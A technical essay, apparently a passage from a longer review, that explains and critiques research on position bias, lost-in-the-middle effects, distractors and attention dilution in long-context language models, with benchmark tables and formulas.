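Here t is the number of layers after the first. The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes by which content can travel a distance of x tokens, and the second factor is the penalty for that distance. The product is largest at x = t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is 19 tokens back in a network of three layers and about 219 tokens back in one of 24. A stronger penalty therefore moves the peak toward recent text, while more layers move it toward early text. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker bias toward recent text.

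A formula with a single peak can't produce a U-shape, and Wu and colleagues didn't get one from the networks' design alone. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items, each followed by a query from the same class as one of the items. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, more strongly with more layers. The U-shape appeared only when the matching item in training was always either first or last. Even then, the network needed position encoding to learn to favour the last item. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presents the work as having discovered the underlying cause, but it also quotes Wu's advice to fine-tune a model when its training data are biased.

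In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) predicted the influence of each position in a prompt from masking, residual connections and position encoding. They also measured how much each layer of a trained model relies on attention. They compared predicted with measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the prompt, that influence would have to move to turn the prediction into the measurement. It was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for the equal split used in the four-token example, and 0.09 when the prediction used each layer's measured reliance on attention.

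The fit is close, and for some of the models the prediction used no information about the text's content. However, the measured curves are averages over many texts, which smooth out the attention a model pays to a particular relevant sentence. A model could have a U-shaped average and still find a fact in the middle when it needs that fact to answer a question. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between these curves and accuracy for later work. Their values for each layer also come from trained models, so the fit can't separate the effects of the models' design from the effects of training.

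### A curve learned from mixed demands

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, start from what a model has to remember. They trained networks from random parameters on lists of 64 nouns, which let them decide which parts of a list were worth remembering. There were three tasks:

- In free recall, the model repeats the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally.
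- In running span, it repeats only the last few words, between one and seven, so only the end matters.
- In the combined task, it does both for the same list.

The experiments trained models with the designs of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 lists, with 25 passes through them. After free recall training, all three recalled nearly every word, though they tended to begin with the first one. After running span training, they recalled words toward the end of the list better. After the combined training, the two GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model remained almost perfect at every position, and the only change was that it now began its recall at either end of the list.

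In a second set of experiments, closer to ordinary language modelling, the model saw a list of symbols followed by a short stretch of that list, and had to continue the stretch. With a mix of stretches from anywhere in the list and stretches from near its end, the GPT-2 models again showed a U-shaped curve, and Llama showed a much shallower one.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute the weaker use of the middle only partly to training. They gave the free recall task to a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, and to T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The recurrent network strongly favoured the start of the list, while T5 was about equally likely to begin recall anywhere. They attribute the preference for the start to reading in order while having to remember everything, and the preference for the end to tasks that reward using recent text.

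Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether attention sinks explain the preference for the start. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention in many heads although it carries little meaning. They disrupted the layers in which a head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first word, and the combined GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. Running span hardly changed. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage.

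Wu and colleagues and Chowdhury both suggest that sinks follow from masking. Masking partly explains where sinks appear, since even in models where each token can attend to only a limited stretch of text, the sink is the first token of the whole prompt, not of each stretch. But a sink is a high attention weight within one layer, and in Chowdhury's untrained network no single layer favours the first token. That token's influence builds up only across layers, so the theory gives at most a reason why training would make it the sink.

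The list experiments show that mixed demands are enough to produce the curve in a small model, but not that GPT-3.5-Turbo developed it the same way. The combined task rewards the last seven words twice, which nearly guarantees a preference for the end. The study also didn't measure how often ordinary training text requires recall from far back.

### Whether the first bias has to last

The two accounts differ most over the effect of further training. If a model's design keeps it from using the middle well, the curve should persist under ordinary training, whatever the data, but if the curve comes from the training tasks, changing those tasks should change its shape.

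Chowdhury reports that the middle of a prompt still has weak influence after training. In the untrained Qwen2 network, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential. In the fully trained model, measured on 200 texts, the ratio was about 1,000. When Chowdhury trained a new copy for 100 steps, the influence of the middle fell further relative to that of the end. The proposed reason is that if a middle token barely affects the output, the training signal for learning to use it is also weak.

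This evidence is about influence, though, which Chowdhury says isn't the same as accuracy in retrieving facts. The training run was also short, covering only about 205,000 tokens. The argument about weak signals has a gap too, because a transformer applies the same learned parameters at every position. A model that learns to match questions with answers using facts near the end can apply that skill to a fact in the middle.

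In the four-token example, changing one token's attention weights can undo the starting pattern. If the first layer stays the same, but in the second layer token 4's learned attention weight on token 3 is 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other three tokens, the shares become 0.160, 0.152, 0.365 and 0.323. Token 3 had the smallest share and now has the largest, although the masking and the residual copy are the same.

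Trained networks can also produce curves other than a U. Salvatore and colleagues got three different curves from the same GPT-2 design by changing the task, and one of them was almost flat. Wu and colleagues got a U from one kind of training data but not from the others they tried. A list of 64 words is far easier than a long prompt, but these results are hard to reconcile with Chowdhury's description of the phenomenon as a "structural inevitability". Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Masking can strengthen early positions and residual connections can preserve a preference for late ones, but neither forces a U-shape without further conditions on the parameters and the data.

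*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) examined four trained models layer by layer, on windows of ten words. The preference for recent words grew steadily with depth, while the preference for early ones was slight and faded. Wu and colleagues predict that depth favours the start, but the conflict is probably smaller than it looks because the two studies trace different things. Rahimi and colleagues measured which places in the network carry the information at each layer, and by the last layer everything has to be at the final word, because the model makes its prediction there. The architectural theories trace influence back to the original tokens. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern Rahimi and colleagues found, which supports the view that part of the bias is independent of content.

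A model that starts training with a position bias can still end up about equally accurate throughout the prompt. The design probably gives every model a bias toward early text, and training then strengthens it, offsets it or adds a preference for the end. This would explain why newer models with the same basic design can have weak position effects. Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed at the middle would remove the bias.

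### Subtracting the bias and sorting the documents

Several groups have tried to correct a finished model without retraining it. An early method was attention calibration, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024. It estimates how much attention each position gets regardless of content and subtracts that from the attention it actually gets:

calibrated attention(x) = original attention(x) − baseline attention(x)

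What remains should reflect relevance. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identifies memory use as the method's drawback. The method needs a table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens, which has 10 billion entries per head at 100,000 tokens. Fast implementations of attention save memory by never storing that table.

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, changes the order of documents in a prompt without changing the model's weights. The model starts to generate an answer, and the software adds up the attention from the first generated token to each document. The software then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use information best, and repeats the process. Each round requires one sort and one generated answer.

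If sorting needs several rounds only because position distorts the attention scores, correcting the scores should make one round enough. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, using prompts of about 28,000 tokens in which one of roughly 166 documents held the answer. Most of the documents are irrelevant, so the attention they receive shows the effect of position. The researchers used that attention to correct the scores. The table gives the percentage of 600 questions that two open models based on Llama 2 answered correctly.

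| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round with corrected scores | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For the first model, one round put the right document almost at the end, so the correction did not help. For the second model, which is heavily biased towards recent text, the correction gained 8.7 points but closed only 37 percent of the gap to five rounds. Even these results favour the correction, because Tang and colleagues chose its settings using the same questions on which they report results.

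The study didn't measure why further rounds help. A document in a bad position may get too little attention for any correction to recover it, and moving it partway toward the end may let the model recognise it in the next round. An automated research system designed and ran the study, with human review. The study covers only two older models and one set of synthetic documents, but it is still evidence against treating the position effect as a fixed offset that software can subtract.

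### Steering attention toward marked text

Attention steering raises the attention that a model pays to passages someone has marked. Li and colleagues do this by changing the keys before the model computes any scores, so they don't need the full table of weights. For each marked token, the new key is:

k′ = k + gPk

P is a matrix that picks out the directions in which keys shift when a text becomes relevant to a question, and g sets the strength of the change. The researchers find P in advance by comparing a text's keys when it appears with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. They apply the change only in heads where the two sets of keys differ by a large amount.

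Steering works well when the right text is marked. In one test, a prompt gave an old fact and then a new one that replaced it. Qwen3-4B favored the new fact in 45 percent of cases. Putting asterisks around the new fact raised the rate to 58 percent, and steering raised it to 99 percent.

Li and colleagues then gave three Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which held the answer. Marking roughly the 5th to the 25th passage turned the U upside down, so the models did best when the answer was in the middle. Steering fewer attention heads made the curve nearly flat and only slightly lowered scores at the ends. When the researchers marked all the passages, scores in the middle rose little or even fell, and the U could become slightly deeper. PASTA, an older steering method that edits the attention weights after the model has computed them, mostly scored below the unmodified model.

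On prompts of about 4,400 tokens, the new method added 0.03 seconds to an average run of 0.55 seconds and used almost no extra memory. PASTA added 1.03 seconds, and it used an extra 23 gigabytes of memory when processing ten prompts at once.

The harder requirement is knowing what to mark. A developer who repeats a rule at the end of the prompt has the same difficulty in choosing which rule to repeat. The inverted curve shows that the model could use passages in the middle, but the researchers had told it to favour the middle. Steering and sorting also need access to a model's internal calculations, which developers have with open models but not with Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini.

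## Finding a fact when the wording differs or similar text competes

When the agent in the refund task reviews its code, it has to connect that code with the approval rule, even though the code may only mention a function called "process_return". It also has to distinguish the rule from similar passages in the history. Early tests of long prompts posed neither difficulty, which helps explain why models scored so well on them.

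### Why the first needle tests were easy

A needle test hides a sentence, the needle, in long filler text and asks the model about it. In Greg Kamradt's 2023 version, the filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the question shared words with the needle. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle begins "I think the best writing tip I received from my college classmate". A model can find that needle by matching words, with little grasp of what either sentence means.

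Attention is well suited to this kind of matching. A head that has learned to attend to earlier uses of the same word can score "classmate" well above other words, even in a long prompt. If the needle and question use different words, the model needs a learned association between them, and the gap in scores is probably smaller. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, points out that a needle is also easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the text around it.

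### NoLiMa: the same test without shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the matching words between the question and the needle. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that this opera house is in Dresden and infer that somebody who lives next to it has been to the city. The filler text is extracts from books.

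They tested 13 models, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Each model first got a base score, its accuracy in texts of no more than about 1,000 tokens. Its effective length is the longest tested length at which it keeps 85 percent of that score:

effective length = the largest L for which A(L) ≥ 0.85 × A_base

GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3 percent, so its threshold was 84.4 percent. It scored 89.2 percent at 8,000 tokens and 81.6 percent at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000 tokens. The table shows four of the models.

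| Model | Base score (%) | Score at 32,000 tokens (%) | Effective length (tokens) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 29.8 | 4,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their base score. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added a sentence that contained the question's key word but not the answer.

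Chroma correctly objects that 72.4 percent of the NoLiMa pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge and retrieval together. But the high base scores show that the models had the knowledge and could apply it in a short text. In longer texts, they lost the ability to find the sentence, or to make the connection once other text surrounded it.

Developers have since replaced all four models in the table, but small open models still show the same weakness. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on NoLiMa fell from 30.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 percent at 32,000, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 36.7 percent to 17.2. On an ordinary question-answering task over the same range, each model's score fell only from roughly 85 percent to 76.

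### Newer models on the same items

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on some of the NoLiMa items, using prompts of up to a million characters (about 240,000 tokens). In one item, the needle is a sentence saying that a character has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question asks who can't eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 when the prompt asked only for the answer. The longest prompt was a million characters for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 (700,000) and Nemotron (900,000).

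| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 100,000 | One-hop, longest | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, longest |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
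| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 12 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5's accuracy hardly fell in prompts more than seven times as long as those on which most of the 2025 models failed. Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes on two-hop questions, but no more in long prompts than in short ones. The accuracy of the open models GLM-5.2 and Nemotron declined much as that of the older models had. Each cell had 16 trials, so a difference of one or two answers is not meaningful, and the items came from only two families of needles. The study also included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not in this test.

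The same team built an easier test in which the question shares words with two hidden facts and the filler is thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98 percent at every length up to a million characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 93 percent up to 700,000 characters, but got only about half of the NoLiMa questions right at that length.

Asking models to cite the lines behind their answers raised the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models' scores on the NoLiMa items by 9 to 19 points at lengths of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. GPT-4o mostly did worse with the same request.

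### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma published its report in July 2025 and tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, which is worth more to customers if models handle long prompts badly. Two of the report's three authors, Troynikov and Huber, cofounded the company, and Huber is its chief executive. But Chroma released the code, so others can repeat the tests. The report shows most of its accuracy results as curves, and its text describes their direction without giving scores.

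**Similarity between question and needle.** NoLiMa either removes the shared words or doesn't, whereas Chroma varied the similarity by degrees. The researchers wrote one question and eight needles for each of two kinds of filler, Paul Graham's essays and research papers. To measure similarity they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is:

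similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over five embedding models, the needles for the essays scored from 0.445 to 0.775, and those for the papers from 0.521 to 0.829. Each language model was tested on each combination at eight lengths and with the needle in 11 positions.

In short prompts, the better models did well even with the least similar needles. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for these needles than for the similar ones. The needle's position made no notable difference, which agrees with the weak position effects other researchers found for distinctive facts.

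Chroma concludes that input size was the main cause of the decline, because only the amount of irrelevant text changed. But longer filler also contains more passages that happen to resemble the answer. The researchers searched the filler and read the ten closest results to make sure that none of them answered the question, which doesn't rule out near misses. Suppose that each 1,000 tokens of filler has a 1 percent chance of containing a passage misleading enough to cause an error. The chance of at least one in n such blocks is:

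1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 10 percent for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 63 percent for one of 100,000. In this example, accuracy would fall steeply with length even if length itself did no harm. The needles were writing advice, placed in essays already full of it.

**Added distractors.** In the next experiment, Chroma took a needle that models usually found and wrote four distractors for it. One attributes the advice to a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gives the classmate's worst advice instead of the best. The models saw the needle alone, with one distractor, or with all four. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer prompts. This comparison isolates the effect of distractors much better than the first experiment isolates the effect of length, because a few extra sentences barely change the size of a long prompt.

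Some distractors led to more errors than others, and two of them accounted for most of the wrong answers in one set of tests. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to confidently give a distractor's answer. In the refund task, a confident wrong answer is worse, because an agent that says it can't find a rule gives someone a reason to check.

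Chroma also placed needles about research papers among the essays, and needles about the essays' topics among research papers. Among the essays, the off-topic needles were easier to find. Among the papers, the needle's subject made almost no difference, even though the on-topic and off-topic needles differed more in their similarity to the filler (0.654 against 0.394) than they did among the essays (0.529 against 0.368). Two subjects are too few to support a general rule.

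The researchers then shuffled the sentences of the filler, and all 18 models did better on average. They had reason to expect worse results, because a needle in shuffled text no longer interrupts an argument and so might be harder to spot. Shuffling keeps the length and the sentences the same, so neither can explain the difference. The report offers no tested explanation.

**Long chat histories and short extracts.** Chroma tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, which asks about earlier conversations with an assistant. Some questions asked for the number of days between two events, or for the latest version of a fact that had changed. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the extract. Turning on reasoning raised both scores, but the scores with the extract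 were still higher.

The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. The history gave the dates, but the model replied that it didn't.

This comparison is closer to real use than a needle test, but it changes several things at once. The full history is almost 400 times as long as the extract, it contains distractors, and the model must find the relevant parts before reasoning about them. People chose and corrected the extracts, whereas retrieval software would sometimes pick the wrong passages. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of perfect retrieval, not the benefit of any actual product.

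**Copying repeated words.** In the last experiment, the model had to copy a text exactly, without searching for anything. The text repeated one word, such as "apple", between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in the sequence. Chroma tested seven pairs of words, with 1,090 combinations of length and position for each pair, and scored each copy by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the original.

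Every model copied less accurately as the text got longer, and models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early. Starting at about 500 to 750 words, most Gemini models began to write words that weren't in the prompt. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89 percent of the tasks, sometimes citing copyright concerns, and the researchers excluded these refusals from the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied better than newer Claude models up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens.

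Models fail even at this simple task, but the test is weak evidence about finding a fact in a long document because its output grows along with the input. A model that has already written "apple" 4,000 times has to keep track of its own output, and one early mistake can shift everything after it.

### Reasoning models with one distracting passage

Models that reason before they answer might be expected to notice that a passage is irrelevant. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them on 11 existing datasets, which cover questions about retrieved documents, mathematics and science, social bias and self-preservation, and tool use. Each of the 2,766 examples appeared in four versions:

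- The original problem, with nothing added.
- The problem with a random document.
- The problem with a random conversation between a user and a chatbot.
- The problem with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it.

The researchers filtered out distractors that turned out to be useful. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage by which each model's average score fell, as Lee and colleagues calculate it. The last column shows the fall for hard negatives recalculated with an ordinary average of the 11 scores.

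| Model | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary average |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 | 19.6 | 38.3 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3 | 17.9 | 34.2 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 | 23.8 | 30.3 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2 | 16.1 | 40.5 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6 | 20.4 | 43.9 | 36 |
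| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 80.6 | 45 |

The two calculations differ because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

One score near zero can dominate a harmonic mean. With hard negatives, the smallest DeepSeek model scored 0.8 percent on a customer-service task, down from 10.2 percent without them. That score accounts for more than 70 percent of the sum in the denominator. The paper's headline figure of a drop of up to 80 percent therefore comes mostly from a weak model failing at a task it could barely do. The ordinary averages still fell by a fifth to almost a half, which is a large loss from adding a single passage.

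The drop in scores varied a lot between tasks and models. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that require facts from several news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84 to 33 percent, while gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent. The paper's text says that random distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the social-bias questions from 94.0 to 60.5 percent, but the results table attributes that drop to hard negatives and lists a score of 90.0 percent with a random document.

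More reasoning didn't protect the models from distractors. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were more similar to the question, accuracy was lower and reasoning was longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, which suggests that the models spent the extra effort on content that looked relevant. Tools raised the models' scores on the clean problems but lowered them on the noisy ones. Instructions in the prompt rarely helped. Training that rewarded a model for identifying the useful information did better, but with hard negatives it raised the average score of Qwen3-30B, the largest model they trained, only from 41.6 to 44.4.

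### Similar text when the amount of text stays fixed

Adding a distractor usually makes the prompt longer, so the extra length could cause part of any drop in performance. In *Lost in the Noise*, even a random document lowered the average scores, which could be due to its content, its length or the presence of a second text beside the problem. To separate these causes, an experiment has to replace some of the filler with the distractor instead of making the prompt longer.

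Ghaffari and colleagues hid a numeric code among 50 distractors in every prompt. Distractors in the same format but with a different label, such as "backup code", did not lower accuracy. When they replaced one of the 50 with a decoy that matched the true sentence in everything except the number, accuracy fell by about a third. With two decoys it fell by about two thirds, and with 5 to 35 decoys accuracy stayed between 7 and 13 percent.

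Nothing in the sentences identifies the right number, so a model that guessed would be right half the time with one decoy and a third of the time with two. Accuracy dropped to about those levels, so the experiment mostly shows what happens when a prompt contradicts itself. An agent faces the same problem if its history gives two different approval limits in identical words without indicating which is current, and a better model can't solve that by reading more carefully.

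The effect can be much smaller when a careful reader could reject the distractors. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared on-topic documents with random ones of equal length and found that the on-topic ones hurt GPT-5 mini's performance only slightly more. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that in retrieval, competing passages cause most of the loss that people attribute to length.

The strongest recent models miss fewer facts. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) removed only distractors from the prompts of BABILong, a long-context test, until a quarter of the text remained. A Claude Haiku model's score rose from 19.6 to 27.9 percent, while Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored too close to the maximum to improve. Removing the distractors also shortened the prompts, which may explain part of Haiku's gain.

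*GraphNIAH* (2026), which asks models to reason over networks of linked items hidden in filler, tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on prompts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent across these lengths. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. The type of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia articles, made no clear difference. Both models made many errors at every length, so prompt length was not the main cause.

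## Longer inputs with every relevant fact supplied

When a model misses a fact in a long prompt, it may have failed to find it. To test whether length itself does harm, an experiment has to make the facts easy to find and check whether the model can still use them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this with short problems that models can normally solve. They split each problem into evidence and a question, kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt, put the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

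There were four tasks:

- Sums: the evidence lists the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K, school-level mathematics: the evidence is the problem together with worked steps.
- MMLU, exam questions with four options.
- HumanEval, in which the model writes a short program from a description.

### Copying the facts and using them

In separate runs, the researchers asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference counted as a failure. The table compares the percentage of problems each model solved with the percentage it copied perfectly, with Paul Graham's essays as filler.

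| Model and task | Solved, no filler | Solved, 7,500 tokens | Solved, 30,000 tokens | Copied, no filler | Copied, 7,500 tokens | Copied, 30,000 tokens |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama, sums | 96.0 | 37.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 82.4 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 37.2 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 89.2 |
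| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 43.4 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 40.2 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 68.5 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 96.3 | 91.0 |

The paper summarizes the losses as 13.9 to 85 percent, meaning percentage points, but the two figures come from different input lengths. Mistral lost 13.9 points on MMLU at 7,500 tokens, and Llama lost 85 points on sums at 30,000. Llama's losses on GSM8K were below this range, at 5.4 points for 7,500 tokens and 12.3 for 30,000.

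The results at 7,500 tokens are better evidence than those at 30,000, because both models could still copy at least 92 percent of the problems in every task. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral often failed to copy the MMLU problems, and the prompt nearly filled its 32,000-token window. Copying is also an imperfect check of whether a model can find facts, because a model can copy a list of 50 values in order but has to pick out the right ones to add three of them. Part of the collapse on sums could therefore be a failure to find facts.

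### Blank filler, masked filler and adjacent evidence

Du and colleagues then tried to remove the other possible causes. First they replaced the essays with whitespace, which contains nothing to mislead a model. Next they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Finally they moved the whitespace to the front of the prompt, so that the evidence came right before the question. The table shows how many points each model lost at 30,000 tokens.

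| Model and task | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Masked filler in between | Whitespace first, evidence next to question |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
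| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

On average, the models lost 41 points with essays as filler and 24 with whitespace, so much of the loss came from the essays' content. That fits Chroma's finding that distractors do more harm in longer prompts. Masking the filler was no better than using whitespace, with an average loss of 26 points. Putting the evidence next to the question reduced the loss to 14 points. Llama's result on MMLU was unusual, with a loss of about 20 points in every condition.

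The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the columns mean little. The prompts without filler should have been equivalent in all four experiments, but Mistral's GSM8K score on them still ranged from 64.2 to 70.6 percent.

Three commercial models were tested only with whitespace, and two of them did much better than the small models. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, about 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none on sums. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on any task and gained 6 on GSM8K. Claude Sonnet lost no more than 6 points on GSM8K and HumanEval, but its MMLU score fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so Claude was probably refusing to answer, or answering in a form the scoring program didn't accept. The paper's results for Claude are also unreliable because its text and table name different versions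 of the model, and the figures for sums are identical to those for HumanEval.

### How far dilution explains the loss

A common explanation for length effects is dilution: in a long prompt, the many irrelevant tokens together take attention weight away from the relevant one. If one relevant token scores g higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, its weight is:

w = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 10, e^g is about 22,026. The last column of the table shows the g that would keep the weight at 0.96.

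| Tokens in the prompt | Weight of the relevant token when g = 10 | g needed for a weight of 0.96 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove more generally that the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length to guarantee the relevant token a fixed weight. They also argue that reasoning before the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the model generates its reasoning with the same attention. If the relevant token gets almost no weight, hardly any of its content reaches the reasoning.

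In one set of experiments, small Qwen3 models looked for a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, or for one wrong entry in a bank's transaction log. Accuracy fell sharply as the text grew. Reasoning helped with short texts but hardly at all with the longest. The added code and transactions resembled what the models were looking for, so distractors may explain part of the decline. The researchers got better results by briefly training the model on the prompt itself, changing only the part of the network that produces queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document tests.

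*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) measured dilution directly, using the entropy of attention, which is higher when the weights are more spread out. In a network with ordinary attention, entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, which is equivalent to going from an even split among about 85 tokens to an even split among about 1,180. Attention therefore spread out faster than the text grew. Increasing the differences between attention scores recovered much of the lost retrieval accuracy.

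*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers a similar remedy, which multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 2 at a million. The gap of 10 then becomes 20, which raises the relevant token's weight from 0.02 to 0.998.

But dilution can't explain why the two models lost between 7.9 and 50 points with masked filler. A masked token has a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the denominator, so n is the same as in the short prompt.

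The remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question. Because of position encoding, moving the question 30,000 positions away from the evidence changes the attention scores between them, even if the model can't attend to anything in the gap. Du and colleagues link the loss to a training bias that other researchers had already proposed. A model may have had little practice using text that far back.

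Distance doesn't fully explain the loss either, because the models still lost 7 to 20 points when the evidence was right before the question. They could attend to the whitespace again in that test, so dilution may explain the drop. The researchers didn't test masked filler and adjacent evidence together, but that combination should give nearly the same answers as the short prompt. The distance between evidence and question and the number of competing tokens would be the same, so the network would do the same calculation, apart from anything left at the very start of the prompt. The effect that the paper attributes to length alone therefore probably has at least two causes, greater distance and more tokens competing for attention.

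### Shorter reasoning in long prompts

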